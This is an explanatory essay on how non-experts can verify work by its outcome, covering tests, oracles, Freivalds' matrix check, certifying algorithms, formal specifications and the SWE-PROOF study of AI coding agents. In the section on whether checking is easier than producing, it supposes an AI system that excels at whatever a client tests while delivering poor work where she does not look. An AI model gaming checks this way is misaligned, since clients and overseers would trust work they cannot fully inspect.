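# Checking work by its outcome: how non-experts can verify through tests, proofs, measurements and reproduction

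## What it means to check work by its outcome

To check work by its outcome is to judge it by what it does or produces rather than by reading it. People do this most when they have to accept work they could not have done themselves. For example, a shop owner who cannot program orders a small program for her till to calculate discounts: 10 percent off orders of €100 or more, a further 5 percent for customers with a loyalty card, and nothing off gift vouchers. A freelancer or an AI system sends her the file with a note that it is ready. She has to decide whether to let it set her prices.

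The owner could read the code herself, but she would learn very little from its tidy lines and sensible names. A programmer reading it might notice within a minute that it tests for orders of "more than 100" where the owner wanted "100 or more". *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a paper on scientific publishing, argues that nobody can tell from the surface of a scientific work whether it is reliable, because plausibility is what generation produces. Code from a language model likewise tends to look tidy whether or not it is right.

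A client who cannot judge code could trust the freelancer who wrote it. That is often reasonable, especially if he has good references and a contract that makes him pay for mistakes. But references are reports of how earlier jobs turned out, so her trust would rest on outcomes that other people saw in other work. If she pays another programmer to read the code, she has to trust that programmer too, because she cannot judge the second reading either.

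Or she could ring up an imaginary order and look at the price. This is an outcome check, a test of what a piece of work does or yields that doesn't rely on reading the work. The owner is a non-expert, meaning someone who could neither produce the work nor judge it by inspection. She is a non-expert only about code, and she knows far more about her shop than the freelancer does.

Outcome checks come in four kinds:

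- Tests run the work on chosen cases and compare the results with the right answers, as when the owner enters twenty orders and compares the program's prices with prices she worked out by hand.
- Proof checkers are programs that go through a mathematical proof step by step and accept or reject it; when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations in November 2026, both proofs came with a version in the checking language Lean, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relates.
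- Measured results are records of what happens once the work is in use, as when a hospital counts how many patients recover under a new treatment and how many under the old one.
- Reproduction means doing the work again and seeing whether the same result appears, as when a second laboratory repeats an experiment from the published description.

Proof checkers belong in this list because the person who relies on one only needs to see whether it accepted the proof. The program goes through the proof itself, so she doesn't need to follow any of the argument.

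### Specification, oracle and two ways to be wrong

Before the owner can test anything, she needs a specification, which is a statement, in ordinary or formal language, of what the work must do. The three rules she gave the freelancer are a specification, but her sentence about "a further 5 percent" can be read in two ways. Suppose a customer with a loyalty card buys goods for €120. Taking off 10 percent leaves €108, and taking 5 percent off that leaves €102.60. Adding the percentages first and taking off 15 percent leaves €102.00.

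She also needs an oracle, which is a source of the right answer for a given test. Here it could be a pocket calculator together with her own understanding of the rules, or old receipts from the years when she worked out discounts in her head. Without an oracle, she can see the prices the program produces but can't tell whether they are right.

A check can go wrong in two ways. A false accept is bad work that passes. Suppose the program gives the discount only above €100, and the owner tries orders of €80, €120 and €250. Every price comes out right, so she installs the program, and the first customer whose order comes to exactly €100 pays €10 too much. A false reject is good work that fails. Suppose the owner meant the loyalty customer to pay €102.60 and the program prints that price, but she added the percentages in a hurry and wrote €102.00 on her list. She sends the program back, and the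 freelancer spends a day looking for a mistake that isn't in the program. The false accept came from her choice of orders and the false reject from her oracle. Reading the program's answers more carefully would not have helped in either case.

### Why checking can cost less than producing

Checking work by its outcome is worthwhile only if it takes less labour than doing the work. Sometimes it takes almost none. The standard example is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a larger number. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on factoring being difficult. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged the public to find the primes.

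The company later added more numbers to the challenge, including RSA-896, which has 270 digits. Stephen Weis, working with the AI system Claude, factored it on 19 September 2026. *CUDA-MPQS* (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026), a paper on factoring with graphics processors (GPUs), reports that the job ran on up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days and used about 30 GPU-years of computing. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors on a page with hardly any other text. A reader can check his answer by multiplying the factors. Long multiplication on paper would take 135 times 135, or 18,225, products of single digits, which is tedious but needs only school arithmetic, and any home computer can do it in an instant.

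A reader can start on this check without a computer. The two factors end in 919 and 489. Multiplying those endings gives 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. As evidence this is weak. Anyone could invent two long numbers with the same endings, and a checker who stopped here would make a false accept. Multiplying out all the digits removes that possibility. (Whether the two factors are themselves prime is a separate matter, for which computers have another quick test.)

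The multiplication also requires no knowledge of how the producer found the answer. Two weeks before Weis, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had posted 130 digits on the social network X with the words "divides RSA-260", referring to a slightly smaller number from the original 1991 list. He said nothing about his method except for a remark about pencil and paper. Januszewski and Heinrichs record that he had used about 4,900 GPU-days of computing and a modified version of existing factoring software, which he developed with Cognition's AI coding agent Devin. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* supposed instead that he had tried primes at random, seemingly without AI. The magazine was wrong about the method, but its advice to confirm the result by dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number on a calculator was still correct.

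Checking takes less work because the producer has to search an enormous number of candidates for a pair that works, while the checker looks only at the pair proposed. Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that Sudoku works the same way. A solver tries many digits against many constraints, while a checker only goes through the rows, columns and boxes of a filled grid.

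How general this gap is remains an open question in mathematics. Computer scientists write P for the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. NP is the class in which a computer can confirm a "yes" that quickly when given the right evidence. If P and NP were the same, any answer with evidence that is quick to check would also be quick to find, in this rough sense of quick. Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson, who works on such questions, put his confidence at 96 percent in late November 2026. Even a proof that they differ would leave factoring unsettled, because factoring could be easy even if other problems in NP are hard. People have looked for a fast way to factor on ordinary computers for decades and have not found one.

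### Where the saving disappears

Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. In another of Wei's examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. He also gives examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

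*VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of misinformation from language models, compared the cost of generating a false news article with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. With two of the cheaper models, an article cost about a tenth of a cent to generate and more than 20 cents to check. Part of this gap comes from the study's assumption that the fact-checker's reasoning would be priced at a more expensive model's rates. But a single web search cost 2.5 cents, about twenty-five times as much as the article.

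Whether work is easier to produce or to check can also depend on what the producer hands over. It is easy to multiply two large primes to make a 270-digit number, but hard for someone given only that number to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, because nobody knows a quick way to do so without factoring it. The check becomes easy if the maker reveals the factors. So a non-expert who cannot check a piece of work as it stands can sometimes ask for it in a form that includes the evidence.

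The discount program also differs from the factoring answer in how much has to be checked. Multiplying two numbers settles Weis's only claim, but the freelancer has in effect claimed that the program is right for every order a customer might bring to the till. In a shop with 1,000 products, there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five different ones, and the owner can try a few dozen. If somebody tells her that a particular order comes out wrong, she can confirm it with a calculator in a minute, but trying orders one at a time will never establish that the program has no faults.

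### Running, designing and choosing

Wei observes that a task becomes easier to check if someone does research in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and good test cases make it quick to check code that would be slow to read. So verifying involves several jobs, which different people may do at different times.

Running a check means carrying it out and reading the result. If the owner has a list of twenty orders with their correct prices, she can enter the orders into the till and mark any whose price differs from the list. Anyone else who can use the till could do the same.

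Designing a check means deciding what to try and what counts as the right answer. Someone had to think of testing an order of exactly €100. A programmer would probably do it from habit, since confusing "more than" with "at least" is a common mistake that shows only at the boundary. The owner might think of it too, perhaps because a customer once argued with her about such an order, but she has no reason to from the task alone.

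Choosing a check means deciding that it measures what is wanted. The owner introduced discounts to bring customers back, but even if every price matches the discount rules to the cent, those rules may be losing her money on every large order. Tests of the prices could not reveal that. To choose the right check, she needs her own knowledge of the shop far more than the freelancer's skill.

The factoring example shows the difference. A schoolchild can run the check on RSA-896, and designing it requires knowing only that factors multiply back to the original number. But if someone reads the news and wants to know whether her own encrypted files are safe, the multiplication can't tell her, because it shows only that the factors are correct. The recommended minimum key size is now 2,048 bits, and *New RSA number factored* (2026) estimates that breaking such a key would take roughly ten billion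 times as much effort as factoring RSA-260, using the methods known at the time. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) has to explain to an audience of programmers that Weis's run recovered no such key.

Wei's example of an easy check seems harder in this light. He writes that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can certainly open the site and post a photograph. But a site that works properly also keeps passwords safe and doesn't lose pictures when a million people post at once, and she would have to know enough to ask about these things. Of the three jobs, only running the check clearly requires no expertise.

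*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a simple model of the human effort that remains when AI does a task. In the model, automatic checking reduces the effort people spend on reviewing and correcting. Even with perfect checking, they still have to specify what they want, because being able to recognise a correct result does not tell them what it should be. The effort of specifying grows with how much of the task is new. This conclusion rests on assumptions rather than measurement, but the shop owner's loyalty discount supports it on a small scale, since even with a perfect checker she would have had to decide between €102.60 and €102.00.

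Checking work by its outcome has become more pressing as AI has made work cheaper to produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while delays in learning the results and a scarcity of experts raise the cost of verification. The paper argues that verifying some tasks could become too expensive to be worthwhile, even where it is technically possible. Outcome checks that non-experts can carry out might hold that cost down by saving experts' time, but how far they can do so depends on who has to design and choose them.

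The usefulness of checking work by its outcome depends on how much of the producer's skill a person still needs to design a good check and choose the right thing to measure. If a person needs nearly all of it, the shop owner with her twenty orders has saved little more than the typing. If a person needs much less, people can safely accept much work that they could neither do nor read.

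## Deciding whether a task can be judged by its outcome

A client who cannot read the work she is ordering should find out in advance whether she will be able to judge its quality by using it. For some tasks she will learn almost everything about the quality this way, but for others she could use the result for years and learn very little. To find out, she can ask four questions about the task. Asking them takes no skill in programming or mathematics, although answering them sometimes does.

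Whether a non-expert can judge a task by its outcome depends partly on whether she can state completely what would count as success. For factoring, one line is enough: two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is the given number. The shop owner's discount rules took three lines and still didn't settle a loyalty customer's price. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a case where nobody could complete the statement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a test for that, because those values differ from both what he says he wants and what he tends to choose. Even a mathematical proof that one fridge was best would not help him, since he could not tell whether its assumptions about him were right. Software falls in between. Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends,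 asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system, and clearly expects the answer to be no.

To judge a task by its outcome, she has to be able to observe success soon enough to act on it. The bison and broccoli diet fails this test because its effects take years to appear. Even inside a computer, a quick verdict can take more work than a late one. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) discusses a priority queue, which is a program that stores jobs and always hands out the most urgent one. A checker that is allowed to report mistakes later adds only a little work to each step. A checker that must catch every wrong job as the queue hands it out has to do about as much work as the queue itself.

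Whether the owner can test a program by using it depends partly on whether she can undo a failure. If the till overcharges someone by €10, she can refund it, so she can reasonably treat the first week of use as part of the test. She can't do this with a program that might send her customer list to a stranger. She may also learn little from a failure. Wentworth imagines an expensive one-off product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it launches and fails, a worker who built one component still doesn't know whether that component was at fault.

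A task is hard to judge by its outcome when its value lies in properties that ordinary use does not reveal. A website can work normally even if its passwords are not safe, and code that nobody can safely change runs as well as tidy code until something, such as a discount rule, has to change. An owner who cares about these properties needs a separate check for each, or someone who can read the code.

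In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. The list leaves out whether a failure can be undone. A developer training a model can discard a bad solution, but a client may have already installed it before discovering the failure.

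### The best case: Freivalds' check

Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) does very well on all four questions. Suppose a bakery supplies a café and a hotel. Table A lists their orders: the café wants 2 sponges and 1 tart, and the hotel wants 3 sponges and 4 tarts. Table B lists the ingredients: a sponge needs 200 grams of flour and 150 of sugar, and a tart needs 250 of flour and 120 of sugar. The product of A and B is a table of how much flour and sugar each customer's order needs. The hotel's order, for example, needs 3 × 150 + 4 × 120 = 930 grams of sugar.

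With 1,000 customers, 1,000 kinds of cake and 1,000 ingredients, the product has a million entries, and each takes a thousand multiplications by the school method. That makes a billion. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a finished table, C, without working it out again:

1. Toss a coin for each ingredient and keep the ingredients that come up heads.
2. For each cake, add up the grams of the kept ingredients.
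3. For each customer, use these totals and the orders to work out the combined weight of the kept ingredients.
4. For each customer, add up the kept columns of C, and compare.

Suppose C lists 900 grams of sugar for the hotel instead of 930, and everything else is correct. If only sugar comes up heads, the baker works out 930 from the recipes, finds 900 in the table and rejects it. If both ingredients come up heads, she gets 2,530 from the recipes and 2,500 from the table, and again rejects it. The figures agree in the other two of the four equally likely results, when only flour or neither comes up heads, so she has a one in two chance of catching the mistake.

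In symbols, the coins give a column r of zeros and ones, and the baker compares A(Br) with Cr. Because she works out Br first, she never has to multiply A by B. She multiplies a table by a single column three times, which takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

Rao (2018) proves in *Lecture 13* that the chance of catching a mistake is at least one half for tables of any size. If C is correct, the two sides agree however the coins land, so the check never rejects a correct table. If C is wrong, let D = AB − C be the table of errors. Some row of D contains a nonzero error d. Suppose every coin has been tossed except the one for d's column, and the errors in the row's other kept columns add up to s. The row's total error is s if the last coin lands tails and s + d if it lands heads. Since d is not zero, these totals cannot both be zero, so at least one side of the last coin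 exposes the mistake.

Repeating the check with fresh coin flips halves the risk each time. UIUC (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, states that k rounds miss a wrong table with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. For 20 rounds, that probability is less than one in a million, and the checks take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the billion.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one the shop owner gets from trying twenty orders. Twenty random orders would probably all miss a mistake at exactly €100, but a single wrong entry among a million in a matrix product shows up in at least half of all possible coin tosses. This holds even if the producer is dishonest, as long as the baker tosses the coins after she receives the table. If the producer knew the results beforehand, he could choose errors that cancel.

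An older check on ordinary multiplication shows how much the randomness contributes. German high schools used to teach "casting out nines", which the medieval mathematician al-Khwarizmi described. The pupil adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left (4572 gives 18, which gives 9), multiplies the digits for the two factors, reduces the result in the same way and compares it with the digit for the answer. Swapping two digits in the answer doesn't change their sum, so the check never catches this mistake. McConnell and colleagues show that comparing remainders after division by a prime number chosen at random from a large enough range, instead of by nine, catches any wrong product with high probability.

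Freivalds' check works however the producer arrived at C, whether by the school method, a faster one or a guess. The baker only needs to add and multiply to use it, though it took a mathematician to invent the check and prove that it works. The check doesn't cover the recipes. If B lists too little sugar for a tart, the multiplication can be correct and the tarts can still come out wrong.

### Asking the producer for evidence

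Computer scientists have tried to find such checks for many other problems. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) started the theory of program checking. Its checker judges a program's output for one particular input, and may run the same program on other inputs to do so. It must accept the output if the program is right on every input, and it must reject a wrong output with very high probability. If the output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject it.

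In one example, a program answers that two railway maps with the station names removed show different networks. To test this, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, redraws it with the stations shuffled, and asks the program whether the redrawn map matches the first one. If the networks really differ, a correct program gets this right every time. If they are the same, nothing in the redrawn map shows which one it came from, so the program's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. Twenty rounds would almost certainly expose the mistake, without the checker having to compare the two networks itself.

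Someone still has to design the checker, and a non-expert could not do it. According to the abstract of a research grant on program checking, reproduced by Grantome, designing a checker is "only as difficult as designing an algorithm" for the problem, which is also beyond a non-expert. But once one expert has designed a checker, any number of other people can use it.

McConnell and colleagues put more of the burden on the producer. A certifying algorithm has to deliver a witness with each answer, meaning easily checked evidence for that answer. They also require that the user can easily understand why the witness proves the answer. Suppose a host wants to seat her guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If the program finds that this is possible, the witness is a seating plan. If not, the witness is a ring with an odd number of guests, say five, each of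 whom has quarrelled with the next. Going round the ring, the host has to alternate between the tables, so the fifth guest ends up at the same table as the first, with whom he has also quarrelled. She doesn't need to know the theorem that such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible.

A bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, shows why a "no" needs a witness as much as a "yes" does. In 1991 LEDA's developers added a program that decides whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme et al., 2011) reports that the program supplied a drawing when the answer was yes but nothing when it was no. In 1993 a researcher sent in a network that the program had called impossible, together with a drawing of it without crossings. The developers took some days to find the bug. They then changed the program so that, with every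 "no", it pointed out one of two small patterns in the network that can't be drawn without a crossing.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but of no witness for the minimum cut that splits a network in two. Even when there is a witness, the checker can be wrong. Alkassar and colleagues describe a checker for a dating agency that wants to arrange as many dates as possible, with no client in more than one. An earlier published version of the checker left out the test for clients with two dates. The team then used other software to prove a corrected checker right. In a thesis on optimization, Oertel did the same for a checker that works with many solvers.

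### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which she can judge only by using them. She can try on a dress in the shop, but she has to buy a tin of tuna to find out how it tastes. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which normal use never reveals. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient has the same experience afterwards whether or not her appendix was diseased, so she can't tell from her recovery whether she needed the operation.

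Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer (2006) analysed markets where the seller also decides what the buyer needs, as doctors, mechanics and computer specialists do. A driver can see whether her car starts after a repair, so she will notice if the mechanic did too little. But even if it starts, she can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough, and often she can't tell whether he fitted the new part on the bill.

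A single piece of work can have qualities of all these kinds. The shop owner would learn from experience whether the discount program gets prices right, but she can judge part of this before she pays by trying twenty orders. Whether the program also copies her customers' addresses to somebody else remains a credence quality, because no number of orders will settle it. A witness can sometimes make such a quality checkable. LEDA's users had little choice but to believe its bare "no" until the added pattern let them check it.

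### Is checking generally easier than producing?

Wei writes that the gap between solving and checking is everywhere once one looks for it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that people get this kind of impression from a biased sample. They think of problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. The general claim then says only that checking is easier than producing wherever checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone who can program can do that in one line, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

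Commenters objected that this compares the easiest case of producing with the hardest case of checking. A client who asks for a program that stops, and can't make sense of the one she receives, can send it back and ask for a plainer one or for a proof. Certifying algorithms are based on the same demand. It answers the counterexample well, but it works less well against a producer who hides a fault, because work with a hidden fault may not look doubtful. One commenter pointed out that anybody who finds a security hole can prove it by breaking in, but another replied that fixing one hole after another does not show that none are left.

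The cases above don't quite fit either view. One reply to the objections is that claims about all possible inputs are the hard ones to check, especially when somebody is trying to deceive the checker. Yet Freivalds' check can confirm that all million entries are right, even if the producer is dishonest, with a fraction of the computation needed to produce them. It works because any error shows up in half of the possible checks. A fault in the discount program may show up in only one order out of trillions, so the warning about all possible inputs is correct there.

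Wentworth's larger claim is that if he picked an object in his house at random and researched it deeply, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. One commenter had found the opposite, that looking into popular products mostly turned up clever features he had missed. Neither counted cases, and Wei also only lists examples, so how often checking is easier in practice remains unknown.

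Wei and Wentworth contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Wei lists some tasks that take longer to check than to do, and his main prediction is that AI will solve the tasks that are possible to solve and easy to check. Wentworth worries about a client who does not know what to pay attention to. An AI system could become excellent at everything she tests and still deliver poor work wherever she doesn't look. His example is a contractor who sends back a large piece of code. In principle, existing software can prove that the code does what the client wants, but she would first have to express what she wants in a formal language, which Wentworth expects to take at least as much work as writing the code.

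## Writing down what counts as success

A one-sentence specification can be inadequate even for a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers. Suppose a client requires only that the output be in order from smallest to largest. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the program could return an empty list or 1, 1, 1 and still meet her specification, because neither contains a number that is out of order.

She can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the requirement about counts, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. For plain numbers the specification is now complete, because each input has exactly one output that satisfies it.

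For other kinds of list, the definition of success may still leave something out. Say the shop owner wants an alphabetical customer list sorted by town. Adams and Baker live in the same town, and the program puts Baker first. The towns are in order and nobody is missing, but the customers within a town are no longer in alphabetical order. Some sorting methods keep tied items in their original order and others don't, but an owner who doesn't know this has no reason to ask for one that does.

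Specialists also write incomplete specifications. Livshits (2026), in *The Specification Spectrum*, recommends testing a sorting program on thousands of random lists instead of a few fixed examples. His sample test checks only that no number in the output is larger than the next, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The fixed examples he presents as the weaker method, such as 1, 3, 2 becoming 1, 2, 3, would catch that program. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a similar gap in a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required only that everything in the result be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although an empty result always satisfies it.

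### Too weak, too strong, or about the wrong thing

A specification can be so weak that bad work passes or so strong that good work fails. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) illustrates both problems with a program that merges overlapping intervals, for instance turning bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 into one from 9 to 12. A language model might require the number of intervals to be at least zero, which is too weak because every list meets that requirement. Or it might require that no intervals overlap before the merging starts, which is too strong because the program is meant to merge overlapping intervals.

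A specification can also describe the wrong behavior. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The client may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appeared twice. Either reading can be specified flawlessly, but a proof that the program meets the specification won't help the client if the reading isn't the one she meant.

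This can easily happen when someone derives the specification from the program it is meant to check. Suppose an AI system reads the freelancer's discount program and writes down that orders of more than €100 get 10 percent off. The program satisfies this specification, which now contains the program's mistake at exactly €100. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave language models the task description and a program, without saying whether it was correct, and had them write a formal specification. A wrong program should fail a faithful specification, but some passed because the specification was too weak to expose the mistake or had copied it. More elaborate prompting did not fully prevent this.

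### Specifications for 500 real software problems

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, measured how much a good specification helps in ordinary software. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with the fix the project adopted and held-out tests, which the producer does not see while working. The median fix adds only four lines and removes two.

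For every problem, AI agents wrote formal specifications in three systems, called Nagini, Velvet and Lean. Each system can prove that a program meets a specification for all the inputs the specification covers. One problem was that the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms. The specification for the fix requires every point to lie inside the frame of the plot, and each side of the frame to touch some point. Without the second requirement, a frame a thousand times too large would meet the specification.

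The agents building a specification could see the project's fix, the faulty code and the tests. They also wrote a correct program, which had to meet the specification, and a version with the original fault, which had to fail it. Software then altered the correct programs, making one small change at a time. The specifications rejected about 99 percent of some 25,000 altered programs, which included programs from a second collection of larger problems.

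Other agents, which could not see the project's fix, then attacked each specification. One of their tasks was to write a program that the specification would accept but a reader of the problem report would call wrong. An attack counted only if the proving software accepted the program. If an attack succeeded, the specification went back for revision and the attack became a permanent test.

For example, Django, a framework for building websites, was supposed to clear a record's identifying number after deleting the record, but sometimes didn't. An early specification accepted two wrong programs. After a rewrite, the attackers submitted twenty programs. The specification rejected eighteen, the software could not translate one, and the last one passed. That program cleared the number before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. It also passed the project's own tests, so the specification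 had correctly accepted a program that worked differently.

### What a correct specification was worth

Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 problems to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed. The percentages for formal specifications are averages over the three systems.

| What the agent had to work with | Patches that passed the held-out tests | Patches that passed a stricter check |
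|---|---|---|
| The problem report only | 85.0% | 58.2% (search for counterexamples) |
| The report, plus an instruction to write its own formal specification | 84.8% | 84.7% (proof against its own specification) |
| The report and the names of the functions to change | 88.2% | not measured |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% (proof against that specification) |
| Correct requirements in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (search for counterexamples) |

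An AI auditor searched for counterexamples, meaning inputs on which a patch that had passed the tests went wrong. An input counted only if the agent's patch failed on it and the project's own fix did not. The search found counterexamples for 134 of the 425 passing patches that the agent had written from the problem report alone. That is 31.5 percent of the passing patches. The paper mistakenly gives 26.8 percent, which is the share of all 500 problems. According to a passage in the appendix, nobody had run this audit, but the main results and the list of runs both include it. A similar audit of patches made under another condition found counterexamples for about three in ten.

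A correct formal specification raised the share of problems resolved from 85.0 to 95.1 percent. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change. The function names alone raised the rate to 88.2 percent in the main results and to about 92 percent in four repeated runs, so the rest of the specification added somewhere between four and seven points. Specifications helped more when the fix was spread out, with a gain of about 20 points where they covered more than one function and about 8 where they covered only one.

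The paper concludes that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. But the English requirements also seem to have helped a good deal, which matters to a client who can read English but not Lean. Under the search for counterexamples, the agent got 80.0 percent right with the English requirements and 58.2 percent without them.

When the agent had to write its own formal specification, it did no better than with the report alone. In a separate task, it wrote only specifications, and a panel of three AI auditors accepted 56 percent of them on average. Across four runs with Nagini, the agent wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24 percent of the problems, never for 28 percent, and sometimes for the rest. The agent often fixed a problem without being able to state properly what a fix required. The auditors rejected 51 percent of the specifications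 that accompanied successful patches, compared with 92 percent of those that accompanied unsuccessful ones.

These results have two major limitations. The agents that wrote the correct specifications had already seen the correct fix. A client ordering new work has no such fix, so the 95.1 percent measures how much a correct specification helps but gives little indication of how she could get one. The gain also disappeared when Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger tasks, using 242 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where fixes average 146 lines. The agent resolved 61.2 percent from the report alone and between 55.8 and 59.9 percent with a formal specification. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification drew the agent's attention to only part of the necessary change.

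### The part left free

The auditors judged each specification on five properties, and most of the failures came from incomplete specifications. On average, 42.5 percent of the specifications failed because they constrained only part of the required behaviour, while 13.1 percent failed because they ruled out correct behaviour.

Another Django problem shows how this happens. Anyone could crash a web page with a date form by putting a sixteen-digit year into its address. For ordinary impossible dates, such as 30 February, Django already returned the three numbers as text. Opus's patch treated the giant year the same way, so the page returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The project's developers wanted exactly "0-0-0", which the form would then reject as an invalid date.

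The agent's specification had two cases: a valid date gives a formatted date, and anything else gives "the fallback". It did not define the fallback's text. Both the agent's patch and the developers' fix satisfy this specification. Nagini accepted the agent's proof on the first attempt, but the patch failed the held-out tests. More proving could not have helped, because the specification had merged two cases that needed different outputs. The agent had printed the sixteen-digit text while testing, but took it as evidence that the crash was gone.

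### Comparing a specification with an intention

No procedure can certify that a specification matches an intention nobody has stated. A computer can compare a program with a specification, or one specification with another, because both are written down. If the client writes down more of what she meant, that becomes part of the specification, but no procedure can check the specification against what she still leaves out. Lahiri writes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Ma and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee a match with the intention behind a problem report.

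Bug reports sometimes suggest the wrong fix. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, complained that a list of probability thresholds could begin with a number above 1, and suggested capping it at 1. The developers decided that the first entry was not really a threshold and set it to infinity instead. The held-out tests require infinity, so a patch written to a specification that followed the user's suggestion would have failed.

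Concrete examples can reveal some of these differences. Lahiri and colleagues built TiCoder, a system that generates several programs from one request, looks for an input that gives different outputs, and asks the user about it. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Without seeing any code, the shop owner could likewise answer whether a loyalty customer with €120 of goods should pay €102.60. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40 to 84 percent, but the study doesn't show how people who cannot program would do.

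*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compares specifications of the same task in different formal languages. Where they disagree, the user may discover a second reading of her request, but the comparison cannot show which one she meant. Neither method helps with a misreading that all the versions share, as happened when Opus misread the date problem in the same way in two separate runs.

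A client can also test a specification by checking that it rejects wrong outputs. For the sorting task with the input [3, 1, 2], it should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject an empty list, [1, 2], [1, 1, 1] and the unsorted list itself. The client can run these checks before anyone has written a sorting program. *SpecRL* (2026) scores a specification by the share of deliberately wrong outputs it rejects, and uses a language model to generate those outputs, targeting boundaries and similar weak points. When the work is a repair, the client can also test the specification on the old faulty program, which it must reject.

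A specification can pass all these checks and still be inadequate. The date form's specification rejected the original program because that program crashed. It would have failed the checks only if somebody had thought of a program that returned the wrong text without crashing. The shop owner can easily invent wrong prices, but she is unlikely to think of a customer list with the ties in the wrong order.

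Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem at Oracle Labs, as they describe in *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*. They had assumed that failing tests would give a language model enough information about what the code should do. One program should have read "4.5" as a decimal number and text without a decimal point as a whole number. The relevant test covered only "4.5", and the model wrote a specification that made every number a decimal, yet the patch passed the tests. They concluded that a person has to be available to correct either the patch or the specification.

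### Is it easier to say what one wants than to build it?

Livshits argues that writing a complete specification for everyday software is "often significantly harder and longer than writing the application itself", and that each line of it probably takes more thought than a line of code. Programmers who write code by hand work out what it should do as they go, while someone who writes the specification first has to settle everything in advance. Livshits therefore recommends formal proof only for selected parts of a system, with lighter checks elsewhere.

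SWE-Proof partly supports this view. The English requirements had a median length of 106 lines, about the same as the formal specifications, while the median fix changed seven lines. This compares specifications with repairs, so it doesn't show that a specification for a whole program would be longer than the program. Some work doesn't fit into such a specification. For 22 of the 266 SWE-bench Pro problems, none of the three systems could express the difference between the old code and the new. Most of those fixes only renamed or moved code.

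Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more hopeful. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof runs to hundreds of pages that most people cannot follow. The theorem takes one line: for whole numbers n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If someone writes the proof in Lean, the computer can check it, and people only have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant. Miranda thinks deciding what to ask may be the part people cannot hand over to machines. He admits that checking the formal statement requires a real understanding of it, its definitions and its assumptions, and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Mathematicians have come across wrong formal statements in practice.

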